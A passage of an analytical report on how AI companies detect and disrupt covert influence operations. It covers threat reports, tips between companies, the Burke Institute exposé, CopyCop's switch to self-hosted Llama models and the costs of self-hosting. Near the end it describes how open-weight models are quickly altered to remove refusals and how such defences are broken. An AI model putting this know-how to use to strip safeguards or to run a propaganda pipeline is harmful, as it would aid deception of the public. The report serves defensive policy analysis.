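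### Does catching an operation early help?

AI companies can sometimes find an influence operation before anyone else could, because they may see the campaign plan and the first drafts. Social media companies usually notice an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic says that seeing this material early often lets it disrupt an operation before it gets started.

The objection is that most of these operations would have failed anyway. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category Two, according to Johnson. Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI doesn't solve operators' main problem, which is distribution. "Stop News" also supports the objection, because it had months to build an audience after its first ban and its audience remained small.

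The number of operations a company bans therefore says little about how much influence it prevents. A better estimate would be:

successful operations prevented = bans × share that would have succeeded × share that never recover

If 5% of young operations would otherwise reach a wide audience, and a ban permanently stops half of those, then banning 100 young operations prevents two or three successes. Both percentages are invented, and nobody has good figures for either.

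Preventing two or three operations could still be worthwhile. Banning an account takes a company little effort once it has done the investigation, and it can't tell in advance which operations will succeed. Low engagement early on is poor evidence that an operation is harmless. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* points out that a network with a website, a brand and apparent experts can stay quiet until an election or crisis gives it an opportunity. CyberScoop notes that outside engagement is an important but imperfect measure of impact.

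Some operations do find an audience. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sponsored Discontent" planted long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media, perhaps by paying for them. OpenAI rated it Category Four, although it couldn't measure how many people read the articles. The operation's social media posts about the Chinese dissident Cai Xia got very little engagement. OpenAI found a similar difference in its October 2026 cases, where false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

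Bans are most disruptive to influence operations that were likely to fail, which weakens the case for banning accounts early. The operations that depend most on AI text tend to be networks of fake accounts and websites that few people read. Those most likely to succeed have a radio station, a staffed research center or money for paid articles, and can manage without any particular model.

"Bogus Bylines" is an important exception, because it reached real readers and depended on well-written text. Catching it early could have kept dozens of articles out of real publications, but its known articles appeared from July 2025 to October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the ban. "Dark Clark" wasn't caught early either. In March 2026, more than six months before OpenAI's announcement, the fact-checking organisation Lupa Media debunked a video apparently connected to it. These were the two highest-rated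 operations OpenAI reported that autumn, and both had found an audience before the company reported stopping them.

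## Public threat reports and warnings between companies

An operator who loses an AI account still has websites, social media profiles and perhaps paying clients, none of which the AI company controls. The company can warn people who have some control over them, publicly in a threat report or privately in a tip to another company. In the cost formula, a warning can raise K, the operator's loss from getting caught, and D, the cost of distribution.

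After such a warning, social platforms could remove the operation's accounts, web hosts could drop its sites, clients could leave a firm that the report names, and journalists could stop falling for its invented experts and newsrooms. There is a documented case of a platform removing accounts and some evidence that exposure alerts journalists, but very little evidence about hosts or clients.

### What the companies publish

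Meta has published reports on covert influence campaigns since 2017. OpenAI began publishing threat reports in February 2024 and Anthropic in March 2025. The table compares OpenAI's August 2026 report on the International Burke Institute, Anthropic's September 2026 report and Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | "Very likely" people in Russia, no organisation named | A named firm, state body or political group in most cases | A country, and sometimes a named firm or agency |
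| Accounts removed | "A cluster" | A number in most cases | A number for every network |
| Websites and profiles | The institute's site and some Telegram channels | Samples, with LKM's full list available separately | Lists on GitHub, a public code-sharing site |
| Reach | Breakout rating | Breakout rating for eight of nine cases | Followers, and often advertising spending |

Google and Microsoft publish threat reports too. Asym-intel's *FIMI & Cognitive Warfare Monitor* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, complained that Google gave little detail on how it had traced one small operation to Israel, although it routinely gives more technical evidence for Russian and Chinese ones. Microsoft's reports sometimes overlap with those of AI companies. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of attacking hotel guests' devices, which Anthropic also found in the work of a Russian espionage group that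 used Claude.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta don't report in their case studies how many honest users they banned by mistake. Meta does give running totals of the networks it has found, including 53 from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since it began reporting, but these don't show how many it missed. The companies also rarely follow up on an old case unless the operator comes back, so readers seldom learn what happened after a ban.

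Some omissions in threat reports make it hard to judge AI safeguards. Meta removed an Israeli influence-for-hire network whose Instagram accounts had about 248,000 followers. The network's operators used an AI company's API to write comments automatically, but Meta doesn't name the company. Readers can't tell whose safeguards failed or whether the company closed the operators' account.

Public reports can also come out late. The public may have waited nine months to learn of some operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, and Meta has moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports. Companies can send each other private tips on the day an investigator finds something.

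### What a useful warning contains

Companies often share technical details that help others recognise the same operation. These indicators include web domains, account names, internet addresses and code repositories.

Some indicators stay useful longer than others. An operator can replace a domain name for a few dollars, so a list of fake news sites soon goes out of date. In the LKM case, Anthropic also published a technical identifier that all the sites shared. Anyone who found this identifier on an unlisted site could connect that site to LKM. The operators could remove the identifier by hosting each site separately, but that would take more work than buying a new domain name.

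AI companies and social platforms also see different parts of an operation. In a June 2025 case, OpenAI saw Chinese-speaking users generate 220 comments for a TikTok video that falsely accused the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch of appearing in a pornographic film. The video displayed 199 comments, so the operators had probably written most of them. But OpenAI couldn't tell whether the likes on the operation's videos were real, which TikTok was in a much better position to check. OpenAI said it would lower its rating of the operation if the likes were fake.

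Companies that fight online fraud already have formal systems for sharing such information. Meta passes the scam domains it blocks to an exchange that other companies can use. In May 2026, Meta helped organise a joint action against scam centres in Southeast Asia, in which Coinbase froze more than $3 million in cryptocurrency, Microsoft suspended about 20,000 accounts and Thai police made 63 arrests. The scammers lost money, accounts and staff at about the same time, which is much harder to recover from than a single ban.

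Influence operations would be harder to stop through arrests, because lying about politics under a false name is often legal. Where it is illegal, the operator may work for the same government as the police who would have to make the arrest.

### The tip about a Kenyan marketer

A private warning from OpenAI led Anthropic to an operation in Kenya, which Anthropic tracks as GTG-54004. OpenAI told Anthropic about renewed activity on its own platform by an operator it had apparently acted against before. Anthropic then investigated coordinated posting in Kenya and found the Claude account behind the batches of 50 tweets.

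Many of the tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a planned rise in electricity prices, and used hashtags such as #PowerReliefKE. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election, and targeted the politician Rigathi Gachagua and the former president Uhuru Kenyatta. In several sessions, Claude packaged the tweets with a button that copied them all at once.

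OpenAI's tip was valuable because it gave Anthropic a reason to look more closely at requests that looked much like the user's ordinary promotions for shops, which had a link in every fifth post. A classifier run only on the Claude account could easily have failed to flag these requests.

The case may be an example of displacement, but Anthropic gives no dates for the marketer's work on either platform. The marketer, like "A2Z", may have used both companies' models all along. OpenAI's tip concerned activity on its own platform, so the marketer had evidently not stopped using ChatGPT.

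Because of the warning, the marketer lost access to two suppliers instead of one. A third company that didn't receive the warning would still have treated them as a new customer. Anthropic didn't have the marketer's real identity, so it couldn't give clients a name to avoid either. The warning worked very well for finding the account, but it probably prevented little influence, because there is no sign that the tweets had reached real people.

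Sharing tips also puts honest users at risk, since one company's mistake could make them lose accounts at several. Anthropic investigated the Kenyan account itself before removing it, which is a sensible precaution.

### The International Burke Institute after OpenAI's report

The case of the Burke Institute is a better test of a public report because journalists followed what happened to the institute. OpenAI first investigated AI-generated social media posts and traced them to the institute's website.

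#### The accounts Meta removed

OpenAI had also shared information with Meta, which used it to find and remove seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts. Some belonged to invented analysts and journalists, with AI-generated photographs and videos of them talking to the camera. The operators had also uploaded fake papers by invented authors to real academic websites.

Meta found that the operators of these accounts had spent about $6,400 on advertising. Their Pages had only about 200 followers and their Instagram accounts also had about 200, so the operators had spent at least $16 per follower. Advertisements can reach people who don't follow an account, but this was still a poor return.

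The operation had a much larger audience on Telegram, where its channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Neither OpenAI nor Meta reports that Telegram removed these channels. The documented removals therefore affected a part of the operation that few people followed.

#### What journalists found

The report gave journalists the name of an institute to investigate and a list of people to call. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the institute listed as an expert, told Quiroz-Gutierrez for *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026) that she had no association with it. Two other listed experts, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. CFR, an American think tank, found at least three of its current or former experts on the site, and none of them had heard of the institute.

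The institute had already fooled some people. According to Šlerka (2026) in *International Burke Institute*, its "sovereignty" ranking and several of its studies had appeared in reputable media and academic texts. The ranking placed Russia fourth, behind the United States, China and Switzerland. Radim Polčák, vice rector of Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, did not know the institute listed him as an expert until Šlerka's newsroom contacted him.

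An editor who looks up the institute now will probably find out what it was. This seriously damages an organisation whose only real asset was its apparent respectability, though nobody seems to have measured whether people stopped citing it.

Public evidence lets outsiders check a company's claims, but operators can also use it to fix their mistakes. OpenAI pointed out in its report that the site credited an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist. Within two days, the site had changed the author to Kate Hooper, who had helped write the article.

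The institute denied that it was a front. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI links Tel Aviv-based think tank to Russian influence operation* quotes the institute's claim that it "publishes original research", but nearly all the articles OpenAI had checked were copies.

#### The link to the Social Design Agency

OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts to Russia but not to any organisation there. It also couldn't determine how the operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who seemed to represent the institute.

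Journalists had some of the missing information. In May 2026, they reported on leaked files from the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm that works for the Kremlin. According to the Belarusian news site Charter97 (2026), the files included a plan for a fake research institute in Israel but no proof that anyone had set it up. OpenAI's report then exposed a real institute that resembled the plan. In October, *Write like a 38-year-old Israeli woman* (Lyndell and Aronov, 2026) used leaked SDA files to connect the agency to a wider campaign in Israel that included the institute.

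The leaked budgets suggest that little of such a project depends on ChatGPT. Charter97 reports a budget of $125,000 for the first six months. ipress.ua's *Фальшивий аналітичний центр в Ізраїлі пов'язали з російською пропагандою*, a Ukrainian summary of another investigation, reports about $80,000, plus about 3 million roubles a month for content, opinion leaders and accommodation. At around 81 roubles to the dollar, the monthly payments would bring the six-month total to about $300,000. These were planned amounts, and actual spending may have differed. One journalist who spread the institute's material admitted taking cash for it, then tried to retract that.

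Exposing the institute could waste much more of that money than banning ChatGPT accounts would, because the operators would have to create a new name, website and list of experts before trying again.

#### The end of the website

The institute's website stayed online for about eight weeks after OpenAI's report, then turned into a parody within hours of Lyndell and Aronov's investigation. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) says the "Ilya Boxer Institute" now ranked underwear instead of countries. Its model was Ilya Gambashidze, the head of the SDA.

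The Insider doesn't identify who changed the site. An intruder seems more likely than the operators, since the new pages mocked both Gambashidze and a Russian propaganda outlet. Either way, the site was still online after OpenAI's report and the first wave of press coverage. OpenAI deserves credit for exposing the institute, but other people uncovered much of what was behind it.

### Web hosts and clients

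The Burke case doesn't show a web host dropping a site in response to a report, and other examples are not much better evidence of this. The SDA is best known for Doppelgänger, a campaign that copies the websites of real news outlets. One fake version of the Israeli site Walla used the address news.walla.com.co instead of news.walla.co.il. CORRECTIV's *Inside Doppelganger* (2024) investigated how the campaign used companies in the European Union, so at least some of its suppliers were within reach of European authorities.

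Many Doppelgänger sites went offline after a major investigation by European and American intelligence in September 2024, but several later returned under new domains, according to explainer.one's *The Return of the “Doppelganger”*. This example involves a government investigation rather than an AI company's report, and it's unclear whether the hosts acted voluntarily. The interruption can't have been very damaging, since DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) describes the network as operating continuously from 2022 through 2026.

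There is even less evidence about whether public reports drive away clients. According to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*, an early OpenAI report named STOIC, an Israeli company that had produced pro-Israel comments about Gaza and tried to influence elections in India. OpenAI's June 2025 report named Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines. Its users had ChatGPT write thousands of short comments, mostly praising President Marcos or criticising the vice-president, and prepare sales pitches for the service. There is no public sign that either company lost clients because of the reports.

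OpenAI believes the people behind the Philippine operation tried to return several times after the ban. Those attempts came before OpenAI publicly named the company, so they don't show whether naming it had any effect. Clients of covert services who value secrecy have good reason to avoid a firm that gets caught, but such clients rarely explain in public why they changed supplier, so some may have left unnoticed.

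Naming a firm should have less effect when its main client is a government that approves of the work. Meta publicly linked the SDA to Doppelgänger in 2022, and the United States later imposed sanctions on the agency. In 2026, Meta was still removing new networks linked to the SDA.

### When exposure helps the contractor

A report might even help the contractor it exposes. The SDA's leaked files suggest that it collected Western reports about its campaigns and showed them to its funders as proof of success, as Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2024. If he's right, a threat report could save the contractor work by giving it evidence for its next funding request.

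*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) draws on more than 3,000 leaked documents from the Social Design Agency (SDA) to show that Doppelgänger was only one part of a much larger operation. The campaign that Western investigators wrote about most was therefore not necessarily the most important.

But the agency's funders wanted more than publicity. One of its targets in Israel was to get mainstream media to start discussing a postwar settlement for Ukraine and possible replacements for President Zelensky after two months of work. An article exposing fake websites doesn't meet that target, although a contractor might convince an inattentive official that any coverage counts.

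If AI companies stopped publishing threat reports, a contractor like the SDA could still use other material to exaggerate its success to the Kremlin. *Projects 2026*, a post on Khodorkovsky's blog that translates one of the SDA's files, warns that the figures are the agency's own. Some of the agency's work does reach people. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the SDA to a false video about a luxury flat for Zelensky's mother, which received millions of views.

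The objection is weaker for operations that depend on hiding who runs them. Doppelgänger can keep producing fake news sites after an exposé because each site needs to fool readers only briefly, but the Burke Institute needed editors and academics to trust the same name for years. An advertising agency such as LKM would also have trouble presenting exposure as a success to a client who had paid for secrecy.

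Meta also responds that constant pressure makes the SDA's campaigns worse and reduces their reach, but its own figures don't clearly support this. By late 2024, Doppelgänger's accounts on Meta's platforms were building no audience, and Meta usually blocked their advertisements before anyone saw them. In 2026, however, groups connected to the campaign also began running smaller, more varied operations. One that targeted Armenia's election had about 9,600 followers on Facebook Pages and 10,400 on Instagram. These numbers are modest, but they suggest that pressure may have pushed some operators towards better methods.

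Companies can reduce the risk that contractors use threat reports to promote themselves by reporting an operation's failures as clearly as its ambitions. A contractor would struggle to impress a client with a Category One rating, but might gladly show them the Category Five that OpenAI gave "Dark Clark". Companies should still publish high ratings, but they should be careful about awarding them.

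A private tip largely avoids the problem, because Meta could remove the Burke Institute's accounts without giving the operators a news story to show anyone. But it would not have told Aaronson or Polčák that the institute was using their names, and outsiders would have had no evidence to check.

### Reports that serve the company

Threat reports can also support a company's commercial and political interests. OpenAI depends on new data centres, and its June 2026 report accused Chinese operators of using ChatGPT to stir up opposition to them. OpenAI found no meaningful reach beyond the operation's own activity, but it still devoted a separate report to the subject and described AI infrastructure as "a foundation of US technological leadership".

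The same report covers a second group of accounts, connected to a network that was also likely spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI was therefore investigating an attack on its own reputation as well as on an industry project it supports. It has good reason to investigate such attacks, but also a reason to make the threat look important.

OpenAI acknowledged that the debate over data centres was legitimate and that influence operations exploit people's sincere beliefs. Still, someone who wants to build a data centre could use OpenAI's report to suggest that local opponents are repeating Chinese propaganda. Chinese operators wrote some posts about electricity bills, but that doesn't show whether the bills are rising or why.

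Independent checks matter more when a company has an interest in a case, even though that interest doesn't make its evidence false. Some cases are easier to check than others. Anyone could open the Burke Institute's website, compare its articles with the originals and telephone its supposed experts. Outsiders can also read the posts about data centres, but only OpenAI has the prompts that connect those posts to its users.

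Reports from AI companies, even careful ones, can also make AI seem more important to an operation than it was. In the case of the Burke Institute, OpenAI's report said plainly that the operators used ChatGPT only for promotion. The Insider nevertheless wrote that ChatGPT had created the material the institute published, and CFR's summary said the operation had used ChatGPT to build the institute.

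## Moves to open-weight models

Bans, rate limits and tips between companies don't affect an operator who self-hosts an open-weight model. The two best-documented cases of self-hosting are Russia's CopyCop network and a Chinese police programme of "cyber special operations". Both also involved OpenAI's models, so they offer some evidence on whether a safeguard caused the operators to switch.

### CopyCop's own server

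CopyCop, also known as Storm-1516, is a Russian network of fake news sites. Its main operator is very likely John Mark Dougan, a US citizen who fled to Russia in 2016. Dougan also ran DC Weekly, the fake American site that published GPT-3's notes along with its articles.

Insikt Group's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes the network's early work. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, found 12 sites that had published over 19,000 articles by March 2024, not counting DC Weekly. Most sites seemed to upload a new article automatically every hour. The text contained many signs of OpenAI's models, and more than 90 articles on one site included the operators' prompt, which asked for a rewrite with a conservative stance against the French government.

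By 2025, CopyCop was very likely using altered versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on a server of its own. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) gives several pieces of evidence:

- In March 2025, a web address linked to Dougan showed a login page for software that people use to chat with self-hosted models.
- At a round table in Moscow that January, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model and described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.
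- In a French interview that June, Dougan said the network didn't rely on commercial AI services. The footage showed a program that called software for running models locally.
- A February 2025 article included a note in which the model gave January 2023 as the end of its knowledge, close to the date for the Llama model that Insikt Group suspected.

Models often get such dates wrong, so the note is weak evidence. Dougan isn't a reliable witness either, since CopyCop once set up a fake BBC site to smear a journalist who had written about him. The login page and the program are stronger evidence.

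Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested the Llama theory on 2,646 French articles from 84 CopyCop sites. AI models asked to rewrite a text tend to change it less if it was written by AI than if it was written by a human. The researchers therefore had seven models rewrite the CopyCop articles and a set of ordinary French press articles, and measured how much each model changed. The three Llama models that Insikt Group had named all changed the CopyCop articles less than the press articles, as the theory predicts.

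Two models from the Mistral family did too, and one of them showed the largest difference. The test therefore supports the Llama theory but doesn't show that Llama is the only candidate. All seven models tested were open-weight, so the test also can't rule out that a hosted model wrote some of the articles.

The GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it and at least 100 websites, according to the US Treasury's December 2024 announcement *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*. The payments went through the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation. In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that the data confirmed the centre's funding. Self-hosting had kept Dougan's prompts away from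 AI companies, but it didn't protect the operation's other records.

#### Output before and after

| | Early 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Very likely OpenAI's | Very likely altered Llama 3 models |
| Known websites | 12 | More than 300 new ones by September |
| Known articles | Over 19,000 | No full count; 2,646 in the French sample |
| New languages | English and French | Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, among others |
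| Visible mistakes | Published prompts and notes from the model | The same, plus failed attempts at formatting |

The network set up about 25 times as many sites in 2025 as in early 2024, but registering a website doesn't require a language model. The number of articles may have grown much less. The French sample has about 32 articles per site, compared with about 1,600 per site in 2024. Icard and colleagues could collect only articles that were still online as the sites were disappearing, so the real number was higher by an unknown amount.

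CopyCop was therefore able to expand after leaving OpenAI, though nothing shows that the new model helped it do so. Much of the AI text was meant to make the sites look like real news outlets. Insikt Group found that only six of 35 new sites aimed at Americans had carried CopyCop's own invented stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 published rewritten news.

The stories that attracted readers were usually made by people. In April 2024, one CopyCop site claimed that Ukraine's president had bought a former home of King Charles, and a single post about it got over 250,000 views in a day. Changing the model that wrote the site's filler articles wouldn't have affected a story like that.

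Self-hosting also did nothing to protect the websites. All the sites in the French sample have since shut down.

#### Did a safeguard cause the move?

The network probably made the move between April 2024, when Meta released Llama 3, and October 2024, when the *Washington Post* reported on the server. By then it had good reason to expect trouble, because *The New York Times* had written about Dougan's sites in March and Insikt Group had publicly linked them to OpenAI's models in May.

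The US Treasury says the centre built the server to avoid foreign web hosts "that would block their activity". This refers to expected blocking by web hosts, not AI companies. Dougan gave a different reason at the Moscow round table, complaining that Western models were biased and that there were no very good ones for amplifying Russian news.

Insikt Group does not say that a ban or refusal caused the operators' move to open-weight models. They chose models with the refusals removed, which suggests that they had met refusals or expected to. But OpenAI's models had written thousands of openly slanted articles for them. The published articles come only from requests that succeeded, so the number of refusals is unknown.

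CopyCop was also replacing other outside services at the time. By April 2024, it was running its own video platform and using open-source software to count visitors. Insikt Group saw the visitor software as part of a shift away from Western providers, which sanctioned groups would struggle to use undetected. The best-supported explanation for the AI server is that CopyCop feared losing access to Western services in general. If so, the possibility of a ban may have contributed to the move even if CopyCop was never banned.

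### "Cyber special operations"

The Chinese case involves a documented refusal. In mid-October 2025, the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and soon became Japan's prime minister. As OpenAI describes it, the user's draft already had six parts:

1. post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi
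2. attack Takaichi's position on immigration, partly through emails to politicians from fake foreign residents
3. stir up complaints about the cost of living
4. accuse Takaichi of far-right links
5. direct anger at American tariffs
6. spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

ChatGPT refused to help with the plan, but the campaign went ahead without it. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to edit a status report whose five topics matched the first five parts of the draft.

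OpenAI found traces of the operation online. Accounts on X, the blogging service Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv had posted memes with a hashtag from the report that meant "right-wing symbiont". One Pixiv account listed four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, but they didn't appear to come from OpenAI's models.

The evidence doesn't show that the refusal led anyone to switch to another model, though this looks like displacement. The user had already worked out most of the plan, and the campaign followed it closely, so the operators may have finished it themselves. They had enough people to do so, since one report mentioned 300 operators in the user's province alone and others referred to similar teams elsewhere in China.

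According to a monthly report, teams in the province had also experimented with local models, namely DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this and doesn't say whether the experiments came before or after the refusal. The user later returned to ChatGPT to have the status report edited, so the refusal moved at most one task out of ChatGPT.

Removals by social media platforms probably did more damage. According to the user's own report, the platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts in the first few days. The posts that OpenAI could still find had hardly any audience. No video on one YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108.

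The programme's other work did little better, so the refusal doesn't explain this failure. In one update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or under 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments, which is a low threshold for success.

The operators may have written worse Japanese because they worked without ChatGPT. The hashtag they used in October was awkward, and in November accounts posted the same memes with a more idiomatic version, apparently a correction by the same operators. ChatGPT might have caught the awkward phrase, although a Japanese speaker could have too.

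### Chinese operators who still chose ChatGPT

In June 2026, OpenAI reported two Chinese campaigns whose operators had used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, even though OpenAI blocks users in China and China blocks nobody from using its own models. This suggests that refusals and bans do not regularly drive operators to open-weight models, because if they did, Chinese operators should have been among the first to switch.

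OpenAI called the first one "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators used ChatGPT for the comic strips about data centres and for a lot of routine work, such as writing code to automate logins on several social media platforms, extracting usernames from text and preparing data for spreadsheets. ChatGPT refused to insult the dissident Li Ying for them, but they kept using it for everything else.

The second campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", produced short comments in English, Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan. Its operators also requested cartoons showing President Trump but not China's leader, Xi Jinping. OpenAI rated this activity Category One on the Breakout Scale.

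Russian operators have also stayed with hosted models. "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after its first ban, and the accounts linked to Rybar were still using it when OpenAI banned them. The Kenyan marketer whom OpenAI reported to Anthropic had accounts with both companies.

These cases contradict a prediction in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, which argued in 2025 that covert operations could not reliably depend on another company's servers and said that no state was confirmed to have run a significant operation with a hosted model. Anthropic's 2026 cases include Iranian state bodies and an operation linked to officials in the United Arab Emirates, both of which used Claude, so governments evidently take the risk of relying on hosted models.

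An operator who moves everything to a private server no longer appears in the AI companies' records, so the published cases probably overstate how much operators rely on hosted models.

### What small local models can do

Poor output is an obvious reason to avoid self-hosting a model. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* tested whether models small enough to run on ordinary computers could play political characters convincingly.

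The study used four models, three of them open-weight with 24 to 30 billion parameters and the fourth built into Google's Chrome browser. Each model played eight characters, defined by a political position, a manner and a tone. As each character, it wrote two replies for each of 180 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. One reply responded to the original post, and the other argued against the comment that had changed the poster's mind. This gave 11,520 replies.

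Another local model scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how well its style, tone and political position fitted the character. All four models averaged around 4. Arguing back made the far-left and far-right characters more extreme. The share of their replies that counted as extreme rose from 42–64%, depending on the model, to 69–85%.

None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The models were standard releases, so an operator could have gotten this material without removing any safety training. But the task was fairly mild, since arguing about politics in character is much less harmful than spreading a specific false accusation.

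The models were much worse at following instructions on length. Only 3% to 25% of their replies to the original post came within a fifth of the 300-character target. An operator who needs text to fit a fixed format would have to check the length of each reply, which software can do easily.

The study has serious limits. All the replies were short and in English, and no human judged whether they were believable or persuasive. The judge was also one of the four models under test. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own replies, which got the lowest scores for fitting the character, but it may overlook the same things as the other models.

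The paper cites a persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which a specially trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat GPT-4o in several settings. In the same experiment, training for persuasion tended to make models less accurate, which would matter far less to a propagandist than to an honest company.

#### The gap at the top

Larger open-weight models are much closer to the best hosted ones. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, writes that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, both Chinese, approach the strongest proprietary systems. But few operators could run them at home. The memory a model needs is roughly

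memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Storing them at one byte each takes about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 35 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes apiece. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming computer. Compression can reduce the memory needed for either model, usually with some loss of quality.

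How far open-weight models lag behind ChatGPT depends on the operator's computing resources. A state agency with a data centre can run a model almost as good, while a lone operator with one computer is limited to a clearly weaker one that can still write a plausible political comment. The strongest open model is not necessarily the most useful for influence operations. On InfoOps Bench, the small Ministral models preserved harmful claims about three and a half times as often as Kimi K3.

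An operator can also pay another company to run a large open model. Unlike self-hosting, this doesn't require the operator to have its own hardware, but the company that owns the servers can keep records and close the account.

### Why operators stay with hosted models

Quality, language, price and convenience could all explain why the two Chinese campaigns chose ChatGPT, and the cases allow a rough test of each.

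Quality and language matter most for operators with small models. Icard and colleagues used software to search CopyCop's French articles for text that the model had included by mistake. They found comments on the model's own work in 115 articles, claims to an identity such as an expert with 30 years' experience in 81, and stray English in 42. Together these make up about 9% of the sample. One article ended with a checklist confirming that it condemned President Macron and Ukraine's leadership and was positive about Vladimir Putin.

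Insikt Group suggests that removing a model's refusals made it worse at following instructions. This is plausible, but the models' small size could explain the mistakes just as well. CopyCop and DC Weekly had also published prompts and notes while using OpenAI's models, so poor checking is part of the problem. The 9% figure is approximate because nobody compared the software's results with human judgments.

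These weaknesses don't explain the Chinese campaigns. Their operators could have used large Chinese models, which write fluent English. On InfoOps Bench, an English-language test, DeepSeek's models complied with more of the harmful requests than the GPT-5.6 models did.

Price doesn't explain much either. ChatGPT's free service is attractive to someone working alone, but a technology company with government clients can afford to run an open-weight model itself. Its staff also had to use VPNs, and perhaps pay for them, to access ChatGPT.

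Convenience best fits the evidence on why operators keep using ChatGPT when they could run open-weight models. ChatGPT let them write comments, create and edit images, produce code and tidy spreadsheets in one place. An operator who self-hosts would need several models for this and someone to maintain them. The user behind the plan against Takaichi worked for a programme that had local models, but still used ChatGPT to polish reports. Someone who only wants a better-written report for their boss may not think about operational security.

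Chinese models may also be difficult to use against dissidents, because the political filtering in DeepSeek and Kimi may react to a dissident's name even when the user wants to attack that person. This is speculation, and ChatGPT was no easier to use in the case of Li Ying, whom it refused to insult.

### What it costs to switch

For a move to self-hosting, the switching ceiling includes chips, technical staff and any loss of quality.

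In a test by Icard and colleagues, each model rewrote about 5,000 articles seven times. This took an average of 95.5 hours on one GPU, the type of chip that runs AI models, or roughly 370 rewrites an hour. If every one of CopyCop's 300 new sites had published hourly, as the earlier ones did, two GPUs in an apartment could have kept up, even if the articles were twice as long as those in the test.

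The rest of the estimate needs some assumptions:

- The articles are twice as long as those in the test, so one chip writes 185 an hour. Renting it costs $2 an hour.
- A technician paid $20 an hour spends 40 hours on setting up the model and five hours a month on upkeep. The campaign lasts three months.
- Three-quarters of the hosted model's drafts are usable. The open model spoils a further 9% of those, the share of CopyCop's French articles with visible mistakes.
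- Reviewing a draft takes ten minutes at $5.47 an hour, the wage in the earlier estimate for 9,000 articles.

| Usable articles | Chip rental | Technician | Extra review | Total | Per article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $8 | $1,100 | $60 | $1,168 | $2.34 |
| 9,000 | $143 | $1,100 | $1,082 | $2,325 | $0.26 |
| 100,000 | $1,584 | $1,100 | $12,022 | $14,706 | $0.15 |

The operator also stops paying for the hosted model, which saves between $8 and $840 on a campaign of 9,000 articles. At the price of a mid-range model such as GPT-6 Sol, the saving roughly equals the cost of renting chips.

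Chips are therefore a minor cost. The technician is the largest cost in a small campaign, so a lone operator such as the Kenyan marketer has little reason to self-host. In a large campaign, most of the money goes on checking extra drafts. An operator who already employs a programmer pays less, while one who hires a technician at Western wages might pay three times as much for the technical work. Buying a $3,000 computer would more than double the total for 9,000 articles, though the operator could reuse it in the next campaign.

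CopyCop seems to have saved work by hardly checking its output, but the notes it published gave investigators much of their evidence. This is a disadvantage of using a weak model, though it didn't stop the network from opening hundreds of sites.

These sums are trivial for a state. The GRU was already paying for websites and rent, and the Chinese programme was paying hundreds of salaries. A hosted model's safeguards can't add much cost for an organisation that can replace the model for a few thousand dollars.

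### Safeguards built into open-weight models

According to Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, almost every popular open-weight model is followed within days by versions altered to remove the refusals its developers trained into it. CopyCop's operators could use one of these versions without having to alter a model themselves.

Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, for example by training a model against simulated attempts to do so. Other researchers have broken several of these defences with new attacks that leave the model's abilities intact.

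A second approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from the model or filter it out of the training data. This makes sense for weapons, but propaganda requires no secret facts. A model that couldn't write a slanted article about a politician couldn't write a newspaper column or a campaign speech either.

#### Wrong answers as a defence

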